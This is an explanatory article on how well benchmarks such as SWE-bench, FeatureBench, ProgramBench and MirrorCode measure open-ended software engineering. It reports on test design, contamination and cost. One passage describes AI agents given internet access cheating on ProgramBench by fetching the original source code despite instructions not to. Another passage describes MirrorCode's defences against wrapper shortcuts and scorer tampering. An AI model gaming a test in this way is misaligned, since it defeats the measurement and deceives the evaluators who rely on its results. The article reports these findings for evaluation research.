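# Benchmark coverage of open-ended software engineering

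## What open-ended software engineering is, and the gap identified in 2025

Open-ended software engineering means building a substantial system from goals that leave the main design decisions to the builder. For example, someone might explain what they need a database or booking system for and expect the builder to work out the rest. Turning ideas into whole software projects has become a popular use of language models, according to *ProgramBench*, a 2026 paper. It is hard to measure how well the models do this, and most available benchmarks measure other things.

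Those measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI in 2025, includes a table that pairs software tasks with the benchmarks that track them. A shortened version follows.

| Task | State of the benchmarks in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete snippets of code | Solved (HumanEval and similar) |
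| Fix small real-world issues that come with unit tests | Steady improvement (SWE-bench) |
| Solve well-defined scientific coding problems | Steady improvement (SciCode, RE-Bench) |
| Complete freelance jobs worth hundreds to thousands of dollars | Above chance, steady progress (SWE-Lancer) |
| Complete professional-level hacking challenges | Steady progress (Cybench) |
| Reproduce a research paper's results in code | Early signs to steady progress (PaperBench, CORE-Bench) |
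| Solve substantial open-ended problems, such as developing a new database from high-level requirements | "Arguably no benchmark thoroughly covers this" |

The "arguably" is fair. Epoch regarded the freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer as more open-ended than the issues in SWE-bench, because the tests operate the whole program and give no hint of how to write the code. But the coding jobs are changes to existing software, so they don't require deciding what kind of system to build. The empty row also matters for forecasting, because Epoch makes its projections to 2030 by extending benchmark trends, which it can't do for a task without a benchmark.

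### The parts of a benchmark

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write code and run commands over many steps. It works inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a budget. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. A good model can therefore score poorly if its harness provides too few tools or too little memory or budget. Many software benchmarks cap spending at roughly $1 to $10 per attempt, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. By comparison, a single run on one of the largest tasks in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

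The specification is everything the builder learns about what the program must do. It can range from one line to a thousand-page standard. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, divides a specification into four parts: a goal, an interface contract (how to launch the program and what it must deliver), constraints on what the builder may touch or install, and resources such as data. A specification can be strict in one part and vague in another. Much of the difficulty in measuring open-ended work comes from the interface contract, which graders need but clients often don't supply.

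Grading the result requires an oracle, which is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is right. Sometimes the oracle is a reference program, an existing piece of software whose behaviour counts as correct. Most oracles are written as tests. A unit test checks one small piece of code, while a behavioural test checks the program's external behaviour, regardless of how the code is organised. Benchmarks usually include some hidden tests, which the agent never sees while it works. Without them, an agent could score perfectly by storing the expected answers in a lookup table. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work it is meant to measure.

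Contamination is the presence of a task's solution in a model's training data. Hidden tests don't protect against it, and public code makes it hard to avoid. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark, a checked subset of SWE-bench, as increasingly contaminated and recommends a replacement. Contamination can also be hard to detect, because two programs may look different but do the same thing.

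### Four properties that people run together

People who call a software task "hard" or "realistic" may mean that the project is large, that the specification leaves a lot open, that the result takes a lot of work to check, or that the design has to be new. These properties often occur together in real projects, but a task can have one without the others, so a benchmark that increases one may leave the other three unchanged.

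| | Bug fix | Copy of a known tool | New database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually one or two files | About 16,000 lines in the case of gotree | From tens of thousands of lines to hundreds of thousands |
| What the specification leaves open | Very little | The internal structure | Most of the design, including the interface |
| Checking the result | Run the project's tests | Compare output with the original's | Speed and crash recovery take effort to test; fitness for purpose takes judgement |
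| New design needed | Almost none | Little, since a finished design exists | Anything from none to a great deal |

The size of a software task can be measured in lines of code or in the hours a skilled person would need. The time horizon uses the second measure. It is the human working time of tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. AI can already do large jobs on either measure. MirrorCode is a from-scratch benchmark, meaning the agent starts with no source code and must deliver a whole program. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt Gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands, without seeing the source code. This took 14 hours and $251, while Epoch AI estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

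In *SpecDB*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents produce a working relational database in 23,779 lines, about one and a half times as many as gotree. The database ran TPC-C, a standard order-processing test, for an hour without errors, though at a small scale of ten simulated warehouses. The difference in size alone can't explain why one kind of task has a benchmark and the other barely does.

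The better explanation is that the agent can check its work as it goes. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, said in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that when a task is precise enough, a model can measure its progress and keep going for many times the length of its working memory. The agent in MirrorCode gets the original program's documentation and a runnable copy, so it can settle any doubt about the program's behavior by running it on an input and looking at the output. This makes copying an easy-to-verify task, meaning one whose result the agent itself can check quickly and often.

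Databases can also be easy to verify if someone specifies exactly what they must do. The pipeline in *Bespoke OLAP* (2026) generates an analytical database engine, one for scanning and adding up large amounts of data, in minutes to a few hours and for a few dollars. It takes a fixed set of query templates and some performance goals, so it can time the alternatives and keep the fastest. But the resulting engine handles only queries that fit those templates. Lou and colleagues note that it doesn't parse SQL, the standard database language, and has no crash recovery. Its code is new, but it is quite far from what Epoch's last row describes.

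Novelty is the property that outsiders most easily misjudge. The SpecDB project deliberately avoided asking its agents for an original design, although the resulting database looks like a feat of design. The SpecDB paper argues that language models, left to themselves, tend to choose slow algorithms and then patch the consequences one by one until the whole component needs a rewrite. The agents therefore borrowed designs from nine existing databases, and could read the source code of all nine while fixing problems. This is sensible engineering, and most human builders borrow too, but it makes a working database weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

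### A sample brief

The following brief is fictional, but a client could plausibly write it.

> The company runs 4,000 parcel-locker stations in three countries and needs a database to track every parcel and compartment. Couriers and customers use it through the lockers and a phone app, 60 support staff search it, and five developers maintain it. A parcel's record changes about seven times between drop-off and pick-up. That makes 2 million updates on a normal day and 10 million on the busiest day before Christmas, three quarters of them between 4 and 8 p.m. Support staff must be able to find any parcel from the past 90 days within a second. Every night the finance team adds up the month's deliveries by courier, and this must not slow down the lockers. Once a door has opened, the record of it must survive a crash. Two customers must never receive a code for the same compartment. The stations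 also send a battery reading every hour, and losing a few of those is fine. The database must run on three servers the company already owns, and it should still be suitable in five years, when the company expects to have three times as many stations.

As briefs go this is a generous one, with real numbers in it. It still leaves the builder to decide at least the following:

- The data model. A parcel could be a row in a table, a document with its whole history inside, or a stream of events from which the program works out the current state.
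- The storage layout. Keeping all of a parcel's fields together on disk suits the support desk, and keeping each column together suits the finance team's nightly sum. The builder has to favour one or pay for two copies.
- Transaction guarantees. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Compartment codes need strict rules about what happens when two transactions collide, and battery readings don't. Should the strict rules apply everywhere, or should the developers choose table by table?
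- What counts as surviving a crash. Writing each door opening to disk before confirming it covers a power cut. It does nothing about a dead disk. For that, a second server needs a copy before the first one confirms, which takes longer.
- The query language. Full SQL would let the developers ask anything. A small dialect or a plain set of function calls would be quicker to build and easier to get right.
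- How the three servers divide the work, and what the lockers do when the servers lose contact with one another. They can refuse to open, or open and risk a conflict.
- How much growth to build for now. The Christmas peak comes to about 520 updates a second, so a builder might reasonably put everything on one server, keep the others as spares, and leave the rest for later.

None of these has a single right answer. For relational databases alone, Lou and colleagues sorted the choices that users can see into seven dimensions, with 28 alternatives in total. Taking one alternative from each dimension gives 14,400 combinations, but this figure is only a rough guide because some combinations make no sense and many real systems cover several alternatives at once. Below the level that users can see, they found ten main modules with several hundred implementation choices.

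The choices also constrain each other. Lou and colleagues record 61 links where two parts of a database share a rule that neither can enforce alone. For example, databases keep recently used data in memory and write a log of changes to disk. The memory manager may save a changed page only after the log entry for that change is on disk, and the recovery code relies on that order, so a database can lose data even if each part works correctly on its own.

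This makes it hard to write tests in advance. A hidden test that sends SQL will fail a good database that offers function calls instead. Benchmark authors therefore tend to settle such questions before the agent starts. Even *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose 100 tasks begin with incomplete requests from clients, fixed how to run each program and what inputs and outputs to expect.

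Standard advice on benchmark design has the same effect. Anthropic recommends tasks that have a known working solution and on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. There are good reasons for this. An audit of Terminal-Bench showed that an agent could fail a script-writing task because the tests looked for the file in a location that the instructions didn't specify. But two database engineers could disagree about nearly every item in the list above, so a benchmark author who followed the advice strictly would rewrite or discard the parcel-locker brief.

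This partly explains why the gap remained after the report that identified it. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still described most benchmarking to date as relatively narrow. It said MirrorCode had pushed further, towards large software packages, "albeit in a highly structured setting".

### The work that code-generation tests omit

If the locker company gets its database, somebody then has to keep it running, and that work barely appears in Epoch's table either. In *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, a paper led from MIT, Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) list what software engineers do besides writing new code to order. Engineers restructure working code so that others can maintain it, move it to new languages and versions, and make it faster. They write tests, look for security flaws, review each other's changes, document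 the system and set up the tools that deploy it. Occasionally they prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Some of this work takes a long time. One migration that the paper cites, from version 2.13 to version 3 of the programming language Scala, took a year.

Gu and colleagues found that coding evaluations concentrated on code generation, while most other tasks had narrow evaluations or none. Armando Solar-Lezama, the paper's senior author, criticized popular accounts in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) for reducing software engineering to "the undergrad programming part", where a programmer implements a small function from a specification.

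Some of the paper's judgements about models, made in March 2025, now look dated. Its doubts about large projects, for example, are hard to reconcile with the gotree result. Its account of specifications holds up better. Clients seldom say how much speed they would give up for simpler code, or which security risks they would accept, so the model makes these choices without telling them, and it makes more of them as programs get longer. Gu and colleagues add that some requirements go unstated because every experienced developer already knows them. They give an example from SWE-bench, in which a user of astropy, a Python library for astronomers, asked for support for loading data from a new file format. Developers who add a format conventionally write code both to read it and to save to it, but the models that attempted the task wrote only the code to read it.

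## How benchmarks built from repository issues select small tasks

The astropy task comes from SWE-bench, for years the standard test of coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built it from work that programmers had already finished (*SWE-bench*, 2023), so each task comes with a working solution and a set of tests. This makes grading easy, but it excludes most of the work that a benchmark of open-ended engineering would need, because such work seldom produces both a short request and a matching test.

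### From pull request to task

Users of the code-hosting site GitHub report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Programmers propose changes to a project's code in pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 projects and applied a series of filters.

| What a task needs | What this removes |
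|---|---|
| A popular Python project that already exists | All new projects, and most existing ones |
| A pull request that the maintainers merged | Rejected and abandoned proposals |
| An issue that the pull request resolves | Work that began elsewhere, such as a redesign the maintainers planned among themselves |
| Changes to the project's test files | Work that nobody wrote tests for, including most documentation |
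| At least one test that fails before the change and passes after it | Tidying up code, and most speed improvements, because the program's output stays the same |
| Software that still installs and runs | Changes to versions that no longer work on the test machine |

About one pull request in 39 passed the filters, which left 2,294 tasks. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) that 850 of them came from Django, a framework for building websites.

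The filters also break up large projects. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FeatureBench* that a complete feature often arrives in several pull requests that are spread over time and hard to link. Each pull request might become a separate SWE-bench task, but no single task can cover the whole feature.

For each surviving task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human change, and must produce a patch, a set of edits to the files. The patch succeeds if the hidden tests that failed before the human change now pass and those that already passed still do. The average human solution changes 33 lines in 1.7 files, but a typical one is probably smaller because the largest, at 5,888 lines, raises the average.

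### What the agent inherits

The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines, about 13,000 times as many as the average fix, so nearly all of the design work is done before the agent starts. In one Django task that OpenAI discusses, the login code queried the database even when it had no username to look up. The human fix was two lines that make the function stop early and return nothing. Django's developers had decided long before how to store users, how login methods plug into the framework, and what a method should return when it can't identify someone. The builder of the parcel-locker database would have to make such decisions from scratch.

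Existing code also supplies details that the issue leaves open. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of another benchmark, notes that an engineer can often clear up an ambiguous request by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. An agent that departs from the existing design may fail as a result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that its prompt tells models not to modify the tests because a model might otherwise restructure the code sensibly, rename a method along the way, and fail.

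Inheriting so much code can also make a task harder. In 2023, models often couldn't find the lines that needed changing. Claude 2, the best of them, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search tool picked the files for it to read, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human fix had changed. Finding your way around other people's code is an engineering skill, but a different one from designing a system.

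### Human screening and the rise to 97%

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a setting named "copy" had no effect and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer could reasonably have made the setting work, removed it, or explained it in the documentation. The maintainers decided to phase it out and agreed on the wording of a warning in the pull request discussion. The test passes only if the code gives that exact warning, but the agent sees only the user's question.

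The automatic filters let through many tasks that had several good solutions but a test that accepted only one. OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks that passed. Three developers checked each task for vague instructions and for tests that would reject valid solutions, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded the task. The screening excluded 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

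The screening made the benchmark fairer but left it with smaller tasks. The developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer at least an hour. OpenAI kept as many of those as it could, but Verified contains only 45. If no other long tasks passed the screening, about 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. A longer task probably has more room for an unstated requirement or an overly strict test, so requiring clear instructions and fair tests also limits task size.

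The screening still missed many faulty tasks. In early 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them. More than a third of the 138 had tests that required specific details of the code. For example, one task asks for a change to the diagrams drawn by pylint, a code checker. Its tests require a function named "get_annotation", which isn't mentioned in the instructions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for work the agent couldn't have known about. One such task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in sympy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the issues, but its tests cover all three.

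Scores kept rising anyway. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that runs most models in the same simple harness, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of September 2025, at 70.0%. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because so little was left to measure. The gain was largest on the harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 31% of the 42 tasks rated as taking one to four hours, and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%.

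The 97% score is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that the reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Contamination probably explains some of this, though the reviewers may also have been too harsh, or newer models may be better at guessing what maintainers would want. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered which version of Django had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the instructions didn't. Models have certainly become much better at fixing bugs, but the most recent gains in score are poor evidence of how much better.

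### Larger tasks from the same method

An obvious response is to keep the method and choose bigger changes. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) noted in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need changes to only one or two lines, and they left such trivial edits out of their own benchmark, built at the data company Scale AI. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, including 18 private codebases from startups, and the average solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files.

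The agent also gets more help. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements based on the tests, and where necessary supplied the names of the classes and functions that the tests expect. These additions prevent unfair failures like the one in pylint, but they also settle design decisions that the agent would otherwise have to make. Deng and colleagues describe their results as measuring whether a model can carry out a repair given plenty of detail, rather than whether it can resolve ambiguity.

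Reported scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. A table of the labs' own results from R&D World (2026) lists the same 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), a software vendor's compilation, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%. The top score on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, is lower, at 61.5% for Muse Spark 1.1, but the leaderboard omits many of the newest models. It also lists GPT-5 at 23.3% in the original results and 41.8% in the current table, which includes runs with more steps and no spending limit. Some of the reported rise therefore came from changes in test conditions, not better models.

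SWE-Bench Pro has the same kind of faults as its predecessor. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's mostly automated review judged 27.4% of the public tasks broken, and its human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions ask for one space but the hidden test expects two. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests have the opposite fault and check so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

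OpenAI attributes the problem to the source of the tests. Programmers add tests to a pull request to check that particular change, and have no reason to allow for other ways of making it. Human reviewers had already checked the tasks in both benchmarks, so more careful review may not be enough. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

FeatureBench produces larger tasks by starting from tests instead of pull requests. Zhou and colleagues run one of a project's test files, trace which functions it uses, and delete those that belong to the feature and that a sample of other tests doesn't depend on. The agent must then write the missing feature. The deleted code may have come from any number of pull requests, and it averages 790 lines in 15.7 files for tasks set inside an existing project. But a feature can become a task only if it has a test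 file, and the agent must follow the interface that the tests use.

The instructions have grown along with the solutions. They average about 4,800 words and specify how to call each function and what it takes and returns. SWE-bench issues average 195 words and their fixes 33 lines, so both benchmarks provide about six words of instructions per line of solution. The parcel-locker brief is about as long as an average SWE-bench issue, but the database it describes could easily run to 20,000 lines.

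Even with such detailed instructions, FeatureBench was hard for the models of early 2026. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5% of its 200 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0%, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified. On a 30-task subset, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 6 tasks and the later Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14.

Length alone doesn't explain the low scores. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the 30-task subset with the tests visible, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 19 tasks instead of 6, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 18 instead of 3. Some of these agents may have written code just to satisfy the tests, but most probably benefited from knowing exactly what the tests required and being able to check their work against them. If so, these models could often write hundreds of lines of suitable code when the requirements were precise.

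FeatureBench also includes a few tasks that give the agent the interface but none of the surrounding code. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 5.9% of these, compared with 13.9% of the tasks set inside an existing project. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the missing codebase makes the work substantially harder. That is plausible, but the percentages imply that there were only 34 such tasks, of which GPT-5.1-Codex solved two. Two of the weaker models scored slightly higher without the codebase.

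### The case for repository issues

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) criticized the benchmark's focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects but still called it one of the best public tests of coding agents. One of its strengths is that its tasks are real problems that someone ran into while using the software and that the maintainers thought worth fixing. Earlier benchmarks such as HumanEval mostly used self-contained puzzles with solutions a few lines long.

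The tests also remove the need for human graders, which makes repeat runs cheap. Vals AI puts the cost of testing Claude Opus 5 at $1.29 per task, or about $645 for all 500 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% for about $50. At these prices, Vals AI could test 88 combinations of model and harness on the same tasks. The SWE-bench team runs every model in one minimal harness, so that differences in score come from the models.

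Comparisons over time still take some care. When Epoch AI improved its harness and raised its token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It had to rerun key models to compare old and new ones fairly, which is much easier with bug fixes than with tasks that take days.

The pipeline can also supply fresh tasks. Jimenez and colleagues suggested testing models on issues posted after their training ended, which would rule out contamination. But fresh tasks make new scores harder to compare with old ones. Verified has kept the same 500 tasks since 2024, which made its scores easy to compare but gave the solutions two years to spread into training data.

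The tests don't fully measure quality. Jimenez and colleagues warned from the start that a language model's code can pass them and still be less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's, and maintainers have since rejected patches that passed.

The method is also easy to copy, which helps explain why small tasks became so common. Zhou and colleagues needed less than an hour of human work to set up all 24 projects. *SWE-Marathon* (June 2026) still described most agent benchmarks as tests of single pull requests, small tickets or exercises lasting five to ten minutes. The SWE-bench team had tried a different approach in May with ProgramBench, a benchmark of building software from scratch.

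## Benchmarks that ask for a copy of an existing program

A finished program can both specify a very large task and provide the correct outputs for grading it. The agent must copy the program without seeing its source code, and the grader gives the original and the copy the same input and compares their outputs. Nobody has to write the requirements or find a pull request with suitable tests, so the task can be as large as the program.

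Earlier benchmarks also started from existing software, but they left the skeleton of the code in place. Commit0 (2024), for example, took 54 Python libraries, erased the contents of every function and class, and had the agent fill them in. *ProgramBench* points out that an agent given a skeleton never has to work out how to divide a program into parts. A benchmark that compares only the behavior of the finished programs doesn't need to provide a skeleton, because its tests don't depend on how the code is structured.

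A team at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released ProgramBench in May 2026. Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, which uses the same idea, in June. The first results looked contradictory, as Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of ProgramBench's tasks but 56% of MirrorCode's.

### How ProgramBench makes its tasks

ProgramBench turns an open-source project into a task in four stages, with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing much of the work.

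1. Choose a project on GitHub that produces a program people can run on its own. Projects in compiled languages such as C, Go and Rust usually do.
2. Compile it. The result is the reference program.
3. Write behavioural tests by running the reference program on many inputs and recording what it does.
4. Set up a workspace for the agent under test. It contains the reference program, the user documentation without any implementation details, and files the agent couldn't reasonably make for itself, such as images. The agent can run the reference program but can't read the file, so it can't convert the machine code back into source code.

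The third stage takes the most care. The test-writing agent can read the source code, the documentation and the project's own tests, but its tests check only what a user could observe, such as the text the program prints or the files it creates. As it works, the agent measures line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests, and adds tests to reach the lines it has missed.

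A test can run a lot of code and still check very little. If it checks only that the program finished without an error, a program that does nothing will pass. An automatic check flags such weak tests so that the agent can rewrite them. A dummy program passed 3.7% of the tests with this check and 18.5% without it. The team then deleted the tests that the dummy could still pass, along with any that the reference program didn't pass every time.

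The finished benchmark has 200 tasks and 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 tests per task. The programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. They include the databases SQLite and DuckDB, the PHP interpreter, and FFmpeg, which converts video and audio.

In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests covered an average of 79.7% of the lines, and the developers' own tests covered 56.8%. In a stricter comparison, limited to 12 projects whose developers maintain a dedicated set of behavioural or integration tests, the generated tests covered 62% and the developers' tests 66%. The generated tests trailed by more than 10 percentage points in four of the 12. In one of these, FFmpeg, they ran less than half of the code, so a copy could pass all of them and still lack much of what FFmpeg does.

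ProgramBench also addresses OpenAI's complaint that some tests in SWE-bench Verified depend on things the agent can't know. In ProgramBench, the agent can run any command on the reference program and see the correct output. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option missing from the documentation, but there seems to be at least one exception. The tests for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, use two commands that the agent's documentation leaves out. The agent could discover them by experiment, but only if it tried the right names.

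### From no solved tasks to a few

A task counts as solved only if the copy passes every test, which is a strict rule when there are hundreds of them. If a copy had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 tests of a median task less than half the time. Real failures tend to cluster, because one missing feature can fail many tests at once, so the rule is somewhat less strict than this calculation suggests. Still, an otherwise good copy can fail because it misses one unusual behavior of the original. The team therefore also reports how often a copy passes at least 95% of the tests, which allows 38 failures on a median task.

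None of the nine models in the paper solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the 95% mark on 3% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models never reached it. All the models tended to do better on small tools such as fzf, which searches lists, than on FFmpeg or PHP.

Scores had risen by May 11, five days after the date on the paper, when an unofficial copy of the *ProgramBench* leaderboard listed GPT-5.5 at 0.5% (one solved task) and at 13.5% on the looser measure.

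Complete solutions are still rare. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic released in September, solved 14 tasks (7%), placing it third among 66 models. Close copies were much more common than exact ones in May, when GPT-5.5 reached the 95% mark on 27 tasks but solved only one. A client might not care much about the difference, because most programs have bugs and an exact copy has to reproduce them.

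It is not certain which models earned the scores. Anthropic's safeguards can divert requests from its strongest models to weaker ones. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this happened on 100% of ProgramBench tasks with the earlier Claude Fable 5. Perhaps the tasks triggered the safeguards because they resemble the reverse engineering that hackers do. Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 handling the requests that Fable 5.1 refused, so those two models may account for some of the 14 solved tasks.

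The agents in these tests have no internet access. ProgramBench tested whether agents would cheat if they had it. It gave four models unrestricted access, told them not to cheat, and had nine AI judges review the record of each attempt. A majority of the judges found cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. In most of the flagged attempts, the agent had looked up the original source code. An engineer on a deadline would do the same, and it counts as cheating only because it defeats the purpose of the test. The true rates are uncertain, since the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for the three models flagged most often. ProgramBench concluded that blocking the internet was safer than trying to detect cheating.

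### MirrorCode

MirrorCode has an eighth as many programs as ProgramBench and gives the agent more help with each.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 200 | 25 |
| What the agent gets | Runnable original and documentation | Runnable original, documentation and example tests |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two thirds |
| Programming language | The agent's choice | Set by the task |
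| Limits in the original paper | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens on all but the largest programs, and no time limit |
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.7 at launch | 0% | 56% |

Each target program has hundreds to thousands of tests, drawn from its own test suite, real-world data and AI-assisted generation. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent. The agent has a tool that runs its code against the visible tests at any time without ending the session, according to Epoch AI. The copy must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages.

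Epoch AI also tried to rule out other shortcuts. An agent might write a wrapper that passes every command to the original program, so scoring takes place on a separate machine that doesn't have the original. The scoring software runs outside the agent's workspace to keep the agent from tampering with it. To test these defences, Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. The leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and copied only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Failed copies typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

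The figure is higher when only the best run by any model on each program counts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper as reporting a perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% on four more. Gotree, the biology toolkit, is one of those four. Its best copies failed only one test, which covers a little-used command for editing date annotations. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, and each rebuild cost $100 to $400. Claude Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code.

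The most difficult target was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Agents also struggled with a mathematics package and with mailauth, a library for checking that emails come from their stated senders. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task that Epoch AI classes as large. The success on pkl doesn't contradict this, even if pkl is a large task, because MirrorCode's developers describe a near-perfect copy as a successful reimplementation but don't count it as solved.

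Line counts don't always reflect how much an agent has to build. One target, qsv_select, selects and reorders columns in a table. Clark gives its size as 87,000 lines, more than pkl. That figure probably covers the whole toolkit the command belongs to, since selecting and reordering columns takes far less code.

Epoch AI now maintains a leaderboard with different settings from the paper's. It uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, one usually the popular Go and the other usually the much less common Ada. The paper used all 25 programs and up to six languages. Each of the leaderboard's 30 tasks gets three attempts, each limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Because the settings differ, a model could score lower on the leaderboard than an older model did in the paper and still be the better programmer. The seven-day limit would also have stopped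 the 19-day run that Epoch AI uses to show how long its tasks can take.

### Run budgets, and why agents stop early

Limits of $1 to $10 per attempt, which made sense for two-line bug fixes, make little sense for whole programs. The gotree run cost $251 over 14 hours. If the spending was roughly even, a $10 limit would have ended the run after about half an hour, and it would have counted as a failure. A chart of such scores would make a budget limit look like a limit on ability.

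In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, the METR researcher joelbkr and a colleague find the same problem in other benchmarks. The unusual machine-learning exercises in WeirdML would each take a person a few hours and so cost hundreds of dollars in wages, but agents spend at most a few dollars per attempt. In PaperBench, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. The METR researchers suggest letting an agent work until its score stops improving or until it has cost more than a person would.

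METR's own expectations were wrong in the other direction when it tested models on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks. It expected extra computing effort to soon stop helping, but scores kept rising in a straight line as it allowed more attempts. These were mostly separate attempts from which METR took the best, and a single long attempt does usually level off. Taking the best also requires a way to identify it. RE-Bench tasks typically show the agent its score as it works, which most clients' projects don't.

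In ProgramBench, agents ended 98.1% of their runs themselves, well within the six-hour limit, so a larger budget would not have helped in those runs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per task. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands, wrote nearly all of its code in one go and submitted it. In 39.5% of its runs, it never went back to change a file. In PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a language model, several agents also stopped early, after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher.

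So the low limits in other benchmarks don't explain why ProgramBench's first scores were so much lower than MirrorCode's. The visible tests probably explain much of the difference. An agent in MirrorCode can run hundreds of tests, see that it passes 83% of them, and keep working. In ProgramBench, the agent has to invent its own comparisons with the original, and it may never learn that its copy gets a case wrong if it doesn't think to check it. FeatureBench's agents also improved when they could see the tests. The choice of programs may matter as well, because MirrorCode put a lot of effort into screening out unfair ones. No experiment has separated these causes, for example by running ProgramBench's tasks with two thirds of the tests visible.

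Cost remains a practical obstacle to this kind of measurement. MirrorCode's leaderboard requires 90 attempts per model, and one 19-day run described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cost $2,600. Newer models aren't always cheaper to run. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

### Whether the models remember the originals

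The target programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode are all open source, so contamination is likely. An agent that has memorized SQLite's source code, for example, can reproduce the program without working out how it behaves.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed on some that did. This is fairly good evidence that memorisation wasn't the main cause of success, because otherwise the programs that showed signs of it should have been the easy ones. Epoch AI accepts that memorisation may still have helped, but expects the agents' abilities to carry over to code that the models have never seen.

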